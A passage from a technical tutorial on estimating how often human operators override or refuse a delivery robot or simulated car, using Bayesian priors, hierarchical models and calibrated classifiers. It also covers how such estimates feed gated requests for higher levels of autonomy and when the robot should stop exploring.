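A good robot can miss these targets because the operator sometimes overrides it by mistake. Suppose the level is acceptable but the operator still overrides 5 percent of attempts. The robot then has a 40 percent chance of getting through its first 18 trials without an override, and a 5 percent chance of getting through 58. More data will bring the upper bound closer to 0.05 but rarely below it, because the true override rate is 0.05. Before setting such a strict threshold, a designer should find out how often the operator overrides by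 mistake.

### Choosing a prior

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate:

Posterior mean = [(*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)] × prior mean + [*n* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)] × (*k*/*n*)

The prior therefore carries the same weight as *a* + *b* observed trials. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of average to estimate how often events occur during a robot's mission. Its priors come from experts or past missions, and it expresses trust in a prior as an equivalent observation time.

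For the delivery robot, tests before deployment are an obvious source for the prior. Suppose it opened 40 doors in tests without an override. If the designer gives these tests full weight, the prior is Beta(1, 41), with an upper bound of 0.07, and the robot meets the 0.15 threshold before its first delivery. Full weight is probably too generous, because the test doors may have been easier or the test operators more patient. Basich and colleagues warn in their 2020 paper that developers can infer from initial testing that a system is more competent than it really is, even when they mean to be cautious. If the designer instead counts each test as a quarter of a trial, the prior is Beta(1, 11), and the robot needs eight more trials without an override to meet the threshold.

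A designer can also choose a pessimistic prior. Using Beta(2, 1) is equivalent to assuming that the operator has already overridden the robot once, and it raises the number of trials needed from 18 to 28. Ten extra supervised attempts at a door are worthwhile if a mistake could hurt someone, but the operator has to watch all of them, and to do so again for every cell.

*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) does the opposite and uses an optimistic prior. Before each attempt, the robot chooses whether to use one of its own controllers or ask a person to steer it with a gamepad. The prior for each controller's probability of success has a mean of 0.8, but its parameters are only 0.245 and 0.0612, so it is worth less than a third of a trial. A single failure in the same situation lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.19. When comparing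 controllers, the robot also adds a bonus for uncertainty, which encourages it to try the ones it has little data on. This makes sense if a failure only means that a person has to spend some time recovering the robot. It would be a poor way to decide whether an operator can stop watching, because uncertainty should count against the robot in that decision.

The choice of prior matters most when the robot has seen few or no overrides:

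| Prior | Mean after 3 trials without an override | 95% upper bound after the same 3 trials | Trials without an override needed for a bound below 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One imagined override, Beta(2, 1) | 0.33 | 0.66 | 28 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.53 | 18 |
| 40 tests at quarter weight, Beta(1, 11) | 0.07 | 0.19 | 8 |
| Confident, Beta(1, 99) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 |

The last prior amounts to a belief, worth 100 trials, that the operator overrides about 1 percent of attempts. Suppose the designer formed this belief at light doors and applies it to heavy ones, where the operator overrides half of all attempts. After 20 attempts and 10 overrides, the posterior mean is 11/120, or 0.09, whereas a uniform prior would give 0.5. Even the upper bound is only about 0.14, so the robot still passes the 0.15 threshold. The upper bound protects against having too little data but not against a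 bad prior, because the formula gives imagined trials the same weight as real ones.

As a precaution, a designer can compute the estimate under several priors and see whether the decision changes. For very rare events such as catastrophic failures, the robot has no observations and the estimate depends heavily on the prior. For these cases, Zhao and colleagues ask experts only for partial statements, such as a 90 percent chance that the rate is below a certain value. They then calculate the lowest and highest estimates that any prior consistent with those statements could produce. This range shows the designer how much the estimate depends on unjustified assumptions.

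### Sharing data between cells

Data from similar cells can also supply a prior. If the operator rarely overrides the robot at nine light doors, they probably won't override it often at a tenth. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test one treatment on several subtypes of a disease with few patients in each. *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses* (Brock, 2023) describes a method, first published by Thall and colleagues in 2003, in which good results in one subtype raise the expectations for the others.

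A hierarchical model is a compromise between treating all doors as identical and treating each one separately. Every door has its own override rate, but the rates come from a common Beta distribution, which the model estimates from all the doors together. *Hierarchical Models* describes that distribution by its mean, *a*/(*a* + *b*), and its concentration, *a* + *b*. A high concentration means that the doors are much alike, so the estimate for each door relies heavily on data from the others. If the operator almost never steps in at half the doors and almost always does at the other half, the concentration will be low and each door's estimate will depend mostly on its own data. The statistical software project Stan provides a worked example for repeated yes-or-no trials, along with an alternative that puts a normal distribution on the log odds.

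Suppose the other doors give a mean of 0.1 and a concentration of 10, which is a Beta(1, 9) prior. (A full analysis would also allow for uncertainty in both figures.) A new door then needs 10 trials without an override, instead of 18, to pass the 0.15 threshold. But if the new door is heavy and the operator overrides the first three attempts, the estimated rate rises only to 4/13, or 0.31, compared with 0.8 under a uniform prior. Sharing data across doors therefore speeds up learning at typical doors but slows it at unusual doors, which may be the dangerous ones.

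Rigter and colleagues share data according to similarity, without sorting situations into groups. A result from one situation counts in another with a weight of

*K* = exp(−*d*² / *l*)

where *d* is the distance between the two situations in the robot's sensor readings and *l* determines how far results carry over. In their test with a real robot, which had to drive through a partly closed door, *l* was 2.1. A failure at distance 1 therefore counted as 0.62 of a failure, and one at distance 2 as 0.15. They chose *l* by letting a half-trained controller make 50 attempts and checking which value best predicted its next 50.

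Across 400 attempts with the door in eight different positions, the method used 142 human demonstrations and had a total penalty of 442, counting 1 for each demonstration and 5 for each failure. A robot that received 142 demonstrations at the start had a penalty of 517. Each was run only once, so the difference could partly be luck, and it reflects better-chosen demonstrations as well as better estimates. The method also records the outcome of an attempt once for every state the robot passed through, up to 50 times. This makes the estimates look more certain than they are, as would counting every second at the door as a separate trial.

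How much feedback to share between situations can also be a safety decision. In the 2020 car simulation, Basich and colleagues let the car apply what it learned on one single-lane road to others, but did not let it generalise across the distance of oncoming traffic. If the driver approved edging out when an oncoming car was far away, the predicted approval at other distances did not change.

Data from human supervisors show why such limits are sensible. *When To Seek Help* (2024) modelled how people supervise a robot on a collection task. When trust was low, the estimated probability that supervisors let the robot act was 0.97 in simple trials and 0.43 in complex ones, giving override rates of 0.03 and 0.57. If nine trials in ten are simple and a designer puts both kinds in one cell, the combined rate is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.57, or about 0.08. The robot would then pass the 0.15 threshold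 even for complex trials, where supervisors with low trust override it more than half the time. When trust was high, the two rates were 0 and 0.06, so merging the cells would have done much less harm.

### Why most cells stay empty

Separating simple trials from complex ones requires another feature, and every feature divides the data further. Suppose the robot has opened a certain type of door 18 times without an override, which gives an upper bound just under 0.15. The designer then distinguishes doors with a person behind them from doors without. If nine attempts fall into each new cell, the upper bound in each cell rises to 0.26 and neither cell passes.

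Each added feature multiplies the number of cells. In the 2022 navigation simulation, the car describes an intersection by whether pedestrians are present, whether something blocks its view, and whether there are zero, one, two, three or four other vehicles. That makes 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 situations for one intersection approached from one direction. The car has five actions and receives informative feedback at two levels, verified and supervised autonomy, so there are 200 cells. Basich and colleagues also list six features that the car can detect but does not initially use in planning. The table adds these features step by step and shows the total number of trials needed to have 18 trials in every cell.

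| Features in use | Cells | Trials at 18 per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, blocked view, number of vehicles | 200 | 3,600 |
| Also whether a vehicle is behind | 400 | 7,200 |
| Also whether vehicles are to the left and right | 1,600 | 28,800 |
| Also whether the car has been waiting, and day or night | 6,400 | 115,200 |
| Also sun, rain or snow | 19,200 | 345,600 |

The feedback profile also depends on the previous level of autonomy. With four possible levels, the count in the last row rises to 76,800 cells, still for one approach to one intersection.

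No operator will supply that many responses. The simulated campus robot received about 275 signals on a fixed route, and about 375 on random deliveries, before it acted at its competence almost everywhere it went. At 18 trials per cell, 375 signals would cover only 20 cells. The robot managed with so few because it generalised from one cell to another, as a classifier does by predicting the response from the features.

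More driving would not fill the table evenly either. Some combinations, such as snow at night with pedestrians and a blocked view, are rare. Others are common, but the robot stops choosing them; once the planner avoids a crosswalk, for example, that crosswalk's cells get no more data. Levels that the autonomy profile does not permit produce no data.

This happened on the campus robot's fixed route. After 150 runs, the robot was acting at its competence in nearly all the situations it could still encounter, but in only about 90 percent of all situations on the map, because it no longer visited the rest. With random deliveries, it reached about 95 percent of the whole map after 150 runs and nearly 100 percent by run 450. A robot with a regular delivery round will therefore have cells with no recent data even after years of work, and if someone sends it to a new building, its estimates there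 will come mostly from the prior.

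## Predicting responses with a classifier, and choosing an estimator

A classifier can estimate how the operator would respond in a cell that has no data. It learns from labelled cases how the label depends on the features, then gives a probability for each possible label in a new case. For the feedback profile, the cases come from the robot's log, and the labels are the operator's signals.

Suppose the delivery robot has never tried to open a heavy door with a person behind it. Counting gives no estimate for that combination, and a Beta estimate only returns the prior. But the log contains attempts at heavy doors with nobody near and at light doors with a person behind them, and the operator overrode the robot more often in both cases than at ordinary light doors. A classifier trained on these attempts might put the override probability for the new combination at 0.6. This assumes that weight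 and people affect the operator's decisions together much as they did separately, which may be wrong.

Since some signals can't occur at some levels, a designer can train a separate classifier for each level, or set the probabilities of impossible signals to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1.

### How a random forest makes a forecast

In their 2022 simulations, Basich and colleagues used a random forest for the feedback profile, with the default settings of a standard software package. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts the logged cases into groups, called leaves, using a series of questions, such as whether the door is heavy and whether anyone is behind it. Training picks the questions that best separate the different responses. To make the trees differ, it uses a random resample of the log for each tree and considers only a few randomly chosen features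 for each question.

A new case falls into one leaf of every tree, and software combines these leaves into a probability for each signal in one of two ways. With *voting*, each tree votes for the most common signal in its leaf, and a signal's probability is its share of the votes. With *averaging*, a signal's probability is its average share of the cases in each leaf.

The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose the operator overrode three of ten attempts at doors with exactly the same features. Because their features are identical, the ten attempts always share a leaf. If the leaf contains nothing else, averaging gives an override probability of about 0.3. With voting, nearly every tree votes for "no feedback", so the forecast is close to 0. At the costs used earlier, 1 for supervision and 10 for an override, the planner's expected cost for a supervised attempt would then be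 little more than 1, when the true average is 4. The share of votes measures how much the trees agree rather than how often the operator overrides, so a designer should check which method the software uses.

Basich and colleagues scored their forests with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For two signals, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of overrides the classifier predicted correctly and FN the number it missed. TN is the number of attempts without feedback that it predicted correctly, and FP the number of false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

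Suppose 20 of 200 attempts ended in an override. A classifier that always predicts "no feedback" is right 90 percent of the time, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 by convention, since the formula gives 0/0. A classifier that catches 12 of the 20 overrides and raises 9 false alarms is right only 91.5 percent of the time, but its MCC is 0.54. Basich and colleagues used MCC to decide whether the robot should start using an extra feature. The new forest's MCC on held-out cases had to be positive and at least 0.2 higher than the old one's.

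A drawback of the MCC here is that it depends only on which signal the classifier predicts, while the planner uses the probabilities. Override probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as a predicted override, although they imply very different costs.

The simulations also favoured random forests, because the software operators followed if-then rules with some random noise. At a right turn, for instance, they overrode the car if something blocked the view, a pedestrian was present and there was at least one other vehicle. Decision trees can represent such rules exactly. People probably follow such rules less consistently, so a forest may predict their responses less well.

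### Other kinds of classifier

*Logistic regression* adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability:

P(override) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

In an invented example, the score is −3, plus 2 if the door is heavy and plus 1.5 if a person is behind it. With nobody behind the door, the override probability is 0.05 if the door is light and 0.27 if it is heavy. With a person behind it, the probability is 0.18 for a light door and 0.62 for a heavy one, where the score is 0.5. The classifier can make this last prediction even if the robot has never encountered a heavy door with a person behind it.

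Logistic regression trains almost instantly, and its weights are easy to interpret. A common rule of thumb is to collect at least ten overrides per weight. With ten features and an override rate of 5 percent, that means about 2,000 attempts, though fewer can suffice if the designer penalizes large weights. Standard formulas give a margin of error for each forecast, but it is valid only if a weighted sum of the features accurately describes how the operator responds.

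A plain weighted sum sometimes can't fit the operator's responses. In the 2022 simulation of a car passing a parked truck, the operator overrides the car for edging out when it can already see the road, and for driving on when it can't. If the road is clear, the operator accepts edging out when the car can't see and driving on when it can. A weighted sum can't score both acceptable combinations above both unacceptable ones, because the two pairs always have the same total score. The designer has to add a weight for the combination of action and visibility, whereas a decision tree can find it from the data.

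*Gaussian-process classification* gives every situation a hidden score and assumes that similar situations have similar scores. The designer chooses the measure of similarity, much as Rigter and colleagues did when they weighted results by distance. With a suitable measure, the method can work with a few dozen cases. Its main advantage is that its uncertainty grows as a situation becomes less like those in the log. The main drawback is computing time, which in the standard method grows with the cube of the number of cases. A few hundred responses are manageable, but a hundred times as many would take about a million times as long, so large logs require approximations.

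*Neural networks*, which pass the features through many layers of weighted sums, can learn directly from camera images. They usually need thousands of labelled cases, or fewer if the designer starts from a network trained on other images. They are slow to train but quick to use, and their probabilities are often overconfident. A designer can estimate their uncertainty by training several networks on different resamples of the data and measuring how much their outputs differ. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) did this with networks that control a robot. If the networks output very different actions, the robot treats the situation as novel and asks for help.

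A designer who has a good idea why operators step in can use a much smaller model. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) assumes that people intervene when a vehicle seems too close to an obstacle to turn away safely. Its model has only three unknowns: how sharply the person believes the vehicle can turn, how much margin they want, and how much their timing varies. The researchers chose the values under which the 440 interventions recorded from eleven people were most probable.

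They then had simulated vehicles turn away from obstacles at each person's learned boundary. Unnecessary interventions averaged 7.3 per trial, down from 12.5 with a boundary based on the vehicles' true turning ability. This was 58 percent of the original number, close to the predicted 55 percent. However, a generic boundary that doubled the size of every obstacle reduced the average to 4.7, and the difference between the generic and learned boundaries was not statistically significant. About 40 interventions per person were enough to predict people's behaviour quite well, but acting on the prediction was no better than giving every obstacle more room. The model also covers only fear of collision, so it couldn't explain an override by an operator who was tired of waiting.

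### Testing for three faults

A classifier can give probabilities that are systematically too high or too low (poor calibration), miss overrides because they are rare in the log, or apply a learned pattern to situations where it doesn't hold (false generalisation). A designer can look for all three with a *reliability table*, which groups held-out cases by predicted override probability and compares each group's average prediction with its observed override rate.

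The following example is invented. Three classifiers, A, B and C, forecast the same 400 supervised attempts, of which 40 ended in an override.

| Classifier | Forecast override probability | Attempts | Average forecast | Overrides | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 0.2 | 340 | 0.01 | 17 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.2 to 0.5 | 30 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.30 |
| A | Above 0.5 | 30 | 0.90 | 14 | 0.47 |
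| B | Below 0.2 | 400 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.10 |
| C | Below 0.2, familiar buildings | 330 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.03 |
| C | Below 0.2, new building | 20 | 0.03 | 8 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.2 to 0.5 | 25 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.28 |
| C | Above 0.5 | 25 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.60 |

**Poor calibration.** Classifier A is overconfident. When its average forecast is 0.01, the operator overrides five times as often, and when it is 0.90, the operator overrides only about half the time. The *expected calibration error* summarises such gaps in one number:

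ECE = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |average forecast − observed rate|

For classifier A, this is 0.85 × 0.04 + 0.075 × 0 + 0.075 × 0.43, or about 0.07.

A designer can often correct poor calibration without retraining the classifier. Platt calibration adjusts the original forecasts with a two-parameter S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression uses a step function that never decreases. Both need labelled cases that the classifier did not train on.

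*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) tested Platt calibration and isotonic regression on a robot's forecasts of whether it would complete its task. For a real robot arm arranging blocks, Platt calibration reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 24.4 percent to 1.8 percent, and isotonic regression reduced it to 3.1 percent. Neither method made the forecasts better at distinguishing successes from failures. The AUC, which is the probability that a random success had a higher forecast than a random failure, stayed at 0.774. Both methods preserve the order of the forecasts, apart from ties, so they can't correct the original model's ranking errors.

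Classifier B gives every attempt a forecast of 0.10. Its ECE is a perfect 0, but its forecasts don't distinguish dangerous doors from safe ones. This can happen when silence so outnumbers overrides in the training log that the classifier learns little beyond the average rate. The problem is visible in the table because all the forecasts fall into one group.

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) had this problem in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* when they trained a random forest to predict an agent's *blind spots*, situations in which the agent makes serious mistakes because it can't detect an important feature. In one of their games, the agent had learned to catch falling fruit but couldn't tell good fruit from bad. Blind spots were rare, so the researchers repeated them in the training data until both classes were the same size (*oversampling*). They then used held-back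 data to choose a cut-off at which the forest flagged about the right share of situations.

A cut-off is enough for deciding whether to ask for help, but a planner needs probabilities, and oversampling the overrides makes them look too likely. If the training data includes every override *w* times, dividing the predicted odds of an override by *w* corrects this. For example, if 50 of 1,000 logged attempts ended in an override, using each override 19 times balances the classes. If the resulting classifier predicts an override with probability 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1. Dividing by 19 gives odds of 0.21 to 1, or a probability of 0.17.

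Oversampling can't make up for situations missing from the log. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured their forests by the F1 score, which is 1 if a forest flags every blind spot and nothing else. For situations not in the training data, the score in the fruit game was 0.99 when a strict software supervisor labelled randomly chosen situations, but 0.46 when the supervisor only corrected the agent during play. Operator overrides resemble these corrections, since they come only from situations the robot reaches.

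Even an imperfect forest helped somewhat in a second game, which had a more lenient supervisor. An agent that never asked for help averaged −316, and one that always asked averaged 13. An agent that used a forest trained on corrections asked 14 percent of the time and averaged −125.

**False generalisation.** Classifier C does well in familiar buildings, but in the new building the operator overrides 40 percent of the attempts for which its average forecast is 0.03. If the designer merged the two groups, the observed rate would be 0.05 and the ECE for the whole table only 0.02, so the fault would be easy to overlook. Testing on randomly chosen attempts also tends to hide it, because they mostly resemble the training data. It is better to test on each building in turn after training on the others.

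The simulated campus in the 2020 work shows how the fault can arise. Its doors are blue, green or red, and what each colour means varies by building. A classifier that learned from colour alone in one building could predict approval for green doors in another building where the operator forbids them. Adding the building as a feature doesn't help until the robot has some responses from the new building.

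In their 2020 driving experiment, Basich and colleagues restricted generalisation for safety. They kept feedback for different distances of oncoming traffic separate and limited how far changes to the autonomy profile could spread. A designer can get a similar effect by training a separate classifier for each distance. Restricting generalisation requires more responses, but the task in the experiment was so limited that the car learned to act at its competence in almost 90 percent of situations from fewer than 60 signals.

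Another precaution is to check whether a situation is familiar before using the forecast. Hoque and colleagues combine a novelty test with a learned estimate of the risk of failure, and argue that the estimate is only trustworthy near the situations it was trained on. In a novel situation, their robot asks for help even when the estimated risk is low. The delivery robot could likewise ask for approval at any door that differs too much from those in its log.

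A reliability table is less trustworthy when its groups are small. If the true override rate is 0.10, a group of ten attempts has a 35 percent chance of containing no overrides. The table also covers only the levels the robot was allowed to use, so good results under supervision don't show that the forecasts would hold without supervision.

### Learning when to ask for help

Some researchers predict interventions so that the robot can ask for help before a person has to step in. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train a neural network to score how likely an expert is to take over. The expert has to watch only the first one or two runs. After that, the robot hands over control whenever the score is high enough.

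The training labels come from comparing the expert's action with what the robot would have done in the same situation. The expert's action gets a target score of −1. The robot's action gets +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set tolerance. As the robot improves, fewer of its actions differ, so its scores fall and it asks for help less often. A further training step spreads high scores back to earlier moments, so the robot can ask before it makes a mistake. The robot asks when its score is higher than 95 percent of the scores from its own recorded situations.

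Cai and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulator, giving each robot-gated method 2,000 steps of expert help. Their robot then completed 82 percent of test drives, close to the expert's 84 percent. ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues' method, completed 58 percent. Without the step that spreads scores back in time, the new method completed only 57 percent, so anticipating mistakes seems to matter a great deal. In a simpler task, navigating four rooms, the full method succeeded in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 42 percent for ThriftyDAgger.

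The experts in these experiments were neural networks, not people. In the first runs, they intervened whenever their action differed enough from the robot's, which is also the rule the method uses to create its labels. The results therefore show that the method can learn a rule it already assumes. People may follow a different rule, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that stalled progress predicted people's interventions better than a poor action did. ThriftyDAgger did less well in the simulator, but Hoque and colleagues had tested it with ten people, who supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, it improved the robots' performance by 80 percent and the people's by 58 percent.

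The score from Cai and colleagues' network is not a probability, so a competence-aware robot couldn't use it directly in its feedback profile. A designer could convert the score to a probability with Platt calibration, given enough recorded responses from the actual operator.

### Predicting whether a forecast is right

Cao and colleagues also trained a second model to judge the robot's forecasts. The original model predicted whether the robot would succeed, and the second predicted whether that forecast would turn out to be correct. It was a random forest with four features:

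- the distance from the current case to the most similar cases in the training data
- the probability the original model gave to its prediction
- the cost so far as a share of the predicted final cost
- the percentage of the task already completed

The second model had an AUC of 0.948 and an ECE of 2.6 percent for the robot arm, and an AUC of 0.939 and an ECE of 0.7 percent in a simulated navigation task. The original model's AUC was lower, at 0.774 for the arm and 0.916 for navigation. This doesn't show that the second model is better at the original task, because the original model was scored on separating successes from failures and the second on separating correct forecasts from incorrect ones.

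The second model also used more data. When Cao and colleagues gave the extra data to the original model instead, its AUC rose to 0.985 in navigation and 0.886 for the arm. Its calibration was still worse than the second model's, with an ECE of 3.9 percent in navigation and 17.1 percent for the arm. The extra data made the original model much better at distinguishing successes from failures, but improved its calibration less than Platt's two-parameter curve did.

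The delivery robot could use the same approach to predict when its forecast of the operator's response is likely to be wrong, and ask for approval in those cases. But this approach needs a lot of data. Cao and colleagues trained the second model on 2,405 samples for the arm and 13,494 for navigation, and their labels were task outcomes, which a robot can collect without an operator. A few hundred operator responses would hardly be enough to train both models. It would be more realistic for the robot to ask for approval whenever the distance to the nearest logged case exceeds a set limit.

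### Choosing an estimator

None of these studies compares counting, a Bayesian estimate and a classifier on the same operator responses, so the comparison below is based mainly on how the methods work. Cao and colleagues compared three classifiers on task outcomes, and the random forest had the highest AUC and the lowest ECE in both tasks. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared ways of combining conflicting labels before training a forest. With randomly sampled labels, estimating label noise worked much better than a majority vote, which usually gave "safe" because safe labels were so common.

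| | Counts | Bayesian estimate | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small samples | Unreliable: no overrides in three trials gives a rate of 0 | Usable, but the prior has a strong influence | Unreliable with few overrides, unless the model is very simple |
| Unseen situations | No estimate | Only the prior, unless cells share data | An estimate, which may be badly wrong |
| Stated uncertainty | None without a further calculation | An upper bound for every cell | Often none, though Gaussian processes provide it |
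| Ease of audit | Anyone can recount the log | Easy, but someone must also check the prior | Hard for forests and neural networks, easier for logistic regression |
| Updating | Add one to a total | Add one to a parameter | Usually retrain on the whole log, which is quick for a few hundred cases |

Counts are enough for a door that the robot has opened hundreds of times with the same operator. A Bayesian estimate is best for deciding whether the operator may stop watching, since that decision needs an upper bound and a record that someone else can check. A classifier is most useful for planning in places the robot rarely visits, as long as the operator is still approving or supervising its actions. A wrong forecast then usually leads to a refusal, an override or a detour. With only a few dozen overrides in the log, logistic regression on a handful of features or a Gaussian process is safer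 than a neural network.

A designer can also combine the methods by using the classifier's forecast as the prior for a cell, just as the average rate at other doors can serve as one. If the forecast has the weight of only about ten trials, the operator's responses will soon outweigh it where it is wrong. The designer should give the forecast little or no weight for a new building or an unfamiliar kind of door, where false generalisation is most likely.

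## Turning estimates into permitted levels of autonomy

A planner uses the estimated human responses to find the most efficient level of autonomy among those the robot may already use. The same estimates can support a request to permit a new level. These decisions are separate because the level estimated to be most efficient is often one that no operator has approved.

### What each level costs

The comparison is easiest for a single action, with the navigation costs of Basich and colleagues used earlier: 10 for handing over, 2 for asking plus 3 for a refusal, 1 for supervision plus 10 for an override, and no human cost for unsupervised operation. Let *p* be the probability of a refusal and *r* the probability of an override. Leaving out the cost of the action itself, and assuming that the operator does the job after a refusal, the levels compare as follows:

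| Level | Expected cost | *p* = *r* = 0.05 | *p* = *r* = 0.5 | *p* = *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Verified | 2 + 13*p* | 2.65 | 8.5 | 14.35 |
| Supervised | 1 + 10*r* | 1.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Unsupervised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Supervision is better than handing over when *r* is below 0.9, and asking is better than handing over when *p* is below 8/13, or about 0.62. Asking is better than supervision only when *r* is greater than 0.1 + 1.3*p*, for instance when an operator refuses 5 percent of requests but overrides more than 16.5 percent of supervised attempts. If the operator refuses and overrides equally often, supervision is always better than asking.

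The simulated car had to choose a different action after a refusal, so the cost of asking depended on the alternatives. If a detour were available at a cost of 4, asking would cost 2 + 7*p*. That is at most 9, so asking would always cost less than handing over.

Unsupervised operation has the lowest cost in every column, even where the operator would stop 95 percent of supervised attempts. Cost counts against it only if the robot's own model predicts failure, and in the navigation simulation, predicted failures added too little cost to change the choice of level. Turns at intersections never failed. Overtaking an obstruction cost 1 per attempt and succeeded 20, 50 or 80 percent of the time, depending on the number of lanes. If a failed attempt leaves the car where it was, overtaking at the lowest success rate takes five attempts on average and costs 5, compared with 11 for a driver who takes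 over and succeeds at once. The planner would therefore overtake unsupervised on a single-lane road if the autonomy profile did not prevent it, even though the simulated driver objected to every such attempt.

A robot can be kept from operating unsupervised if its model assigns a high enough cost to an accident. In the obstacle-passing simulation, where a car has to use the oncoming lane, a crash had a very high cost. Suppose that cost is 1,000 and a watching driver would prevent every crash by taking over. If the chance of a crash is *c*, the expected cost is 1 + 10*c* with supervision and 1,000*c* without it, so supervision has the lower expected cost once *c* exceeds about one in a thousand. But this works only for dangers that the robot's model includes with roughly the right probabilities, so limits on the robot's permitted autonomy have to cover the rest.

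Designers have to set the first limits on autonomy before the robot has any human responses to learn from. Allowing only one level per action simplifies planning but may permanently exclude the best plan. With no limits, the robot can find the best plan but may also act at levels nobody wants. Basich and colleagues recommend tighter limits where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians or at large intersections, and looser ones where tests suggest little risk, such as on a highway. Their navigation car could use all four levels on a clear road, but could not drive unsupervised at intersections or behind an obstruction.

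### Asking for a new level

Gated exploration is the procedure by which the robot extends these limits. For a given situation and action, it has four steps:

1. The robot lists the candidates, which are the levels it may already use and any level adjacent to one of them. Two levels are adjacent if no other level lies between them.
2. It draws one candidate at random, favouring levels with a low expected cost.
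3. If it may already use that level, nothing changes. Otherwise, it asks the operator for permission.
4. If the operator agrees, the robot adds the level to its autonomy profile. If the operator refuses, the profile stays as it was.

Because of the first step, a robot that may only hand over or ask can propose supervised autonomy next, but not unsupervised autonomy. For the second step, Basich and colleagues start from a *softmax*, which turns costs into probabilities:

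P(level *l*) = exp(−*q*(*l*)) / sum of exp(−*q*) over all candidates

Here *q*(*l*) is the expected total cost of taking the action at level *l*. At a light door where the delivery robot may use every level except unsupervised autonomy, with the costs from the 5 percent column of the table, the robot draws unsupervised autonomy 77 percent of the time, supervised 17 percent, verified 5 percent, and no autonomy almost never. These probabilities depend on the unit of cost. Dividing every cost by ten would not change the lowest-cost plan, but it would reduce the chance of drawing unsupervised autonomy to 33 percent.

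The 2022 simulations added a tally for each level. Each time the robot does not draw a level, that level's tally rises by the level's softmax probability, up to a maximum of 1. When the robot draws the level, the tally returns to 0. The robot draws levels in proportion to exp(tally), so no candidate is more than 2.7 times as likely as another. This keeps the robot from proposing the level with the highest softmax probability nearly every time.

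A request for more autonomy can be limited to specific conditions. In one of Basich and colleagues' examples, a car's driver very rarely overrides it when it overtakes in daylight, with a clear view and little traffic, so the car asks to overtake unsupervised under those conditions only. The operator could judge such a request better if it included the number of attempts, the number of overrides and the upper bound on the override rate.

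The procedure does not record refusals, so the robot may ask again the next time it draws the level. An operator who agrees by mistake to 2 percent of requests has a 64 percent chance of doing so at least once in 50 requests. A designer should therefore add a waiting period or require new evidence before the robot repeats a request. The procedure also never removes a level once it has been added. If the operator starts overriding more often, the planner may stop choosing a level because the overrides count against it, but the robot is still allowed to use it.

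Basich and colleagues call a system *level-safe* if it may use only levels that the operator would allow, and prove that a system that starts level-safe remains so under gated exploration. The proof is short because the robot gains a level only when the operator approves it. But under their definition, a level counts as one the operator would allow if there is any chance of the operator approving it. A robot can therefore gain a dangerous level through a single careless approval and still be level-safe.

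### The thresholds in the simulations

In the 2022 simulations, software granted permission in place of a human operator, so the results don't show whether real operators would grant the robot's requests wisely. When the robot drew unsupervised autonomy as the level to request, the software added it to the permitted levels if the estimated override rate was below 0.15 in the navigation simulation or 0.05 in the obstacle-passing simulation. The estimate was a random forest's prediction, with no upper bound to allow for small samples.

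Results from simulated operators also give a designer little guidance on where to set the threshold, because the operators followed fixed rules and objected either almost always or almost never. With enough data, a threshold of 0.3 would have separated the two cases as well as 0.15. But the choice matters for a human operator who overrides 12 percent of attempts.

A designer can derive a threshold from the cost of failure. Suppose that every override prevents a failure with a cost of *h*, and that nothing else goes wrong. Unsupervised operation then costs *rh* per attempt and supervision costs 1 + 10*r*. Unsupervised operation is cheaper if

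*r* < 1 / (*h* − 10)

A threshold of 0.15 corresponds to a failure cost of about 17, and 0.05 to a failure cost of 30. Both costs double if only half of the overrides prevent a failure. These thresholds may suit a robot that could scratch paint, but they are far too high for one that could injure somebody. With a failure cost of 1,000, the override rate would have to be below about 0.001, and the robot would need almost 3,000 supervised attempts without an override to bring the 95 percent upper bound on that rate low enough. For dangerous actions, a designer will usually need evidence from engineering tests as well as from operator responses.

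### When to stop exploring

A robot also needs a rule for when it has learned enough. Basich and colleagues use the *expected value of sample information*, which measures how much one more response would reduce expected cost by helping the robot choose a better level:

EVSI = expected cost of the best level now − average expected cost of the best level after one more response

Once this value is below a small limit everywhere, the robot stops exploring and always uses the cheapest level it is allowed.

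Suppose a robot can either attempt a heavy door under supervision or hand it over, and the operator has overridden all nine attempts so far. With a uniform prior, the estimated override rate is 10/11, so the expected cost is 10.09 for supervision and 10 for handing over. One more attempt would have a 1 in 11 chance of no override. That result would lower the expected cost of supervision to 9.33, saving 0.67 on the next attempt compared with handing over, so the value of one more response is 0.67/11, or 0.06. After 18 overrides in a row, an attempt with no override would lower the expected cost of supervision only to 10.05. One more response would then be worth nothing, because the robot would hand over the door either way.

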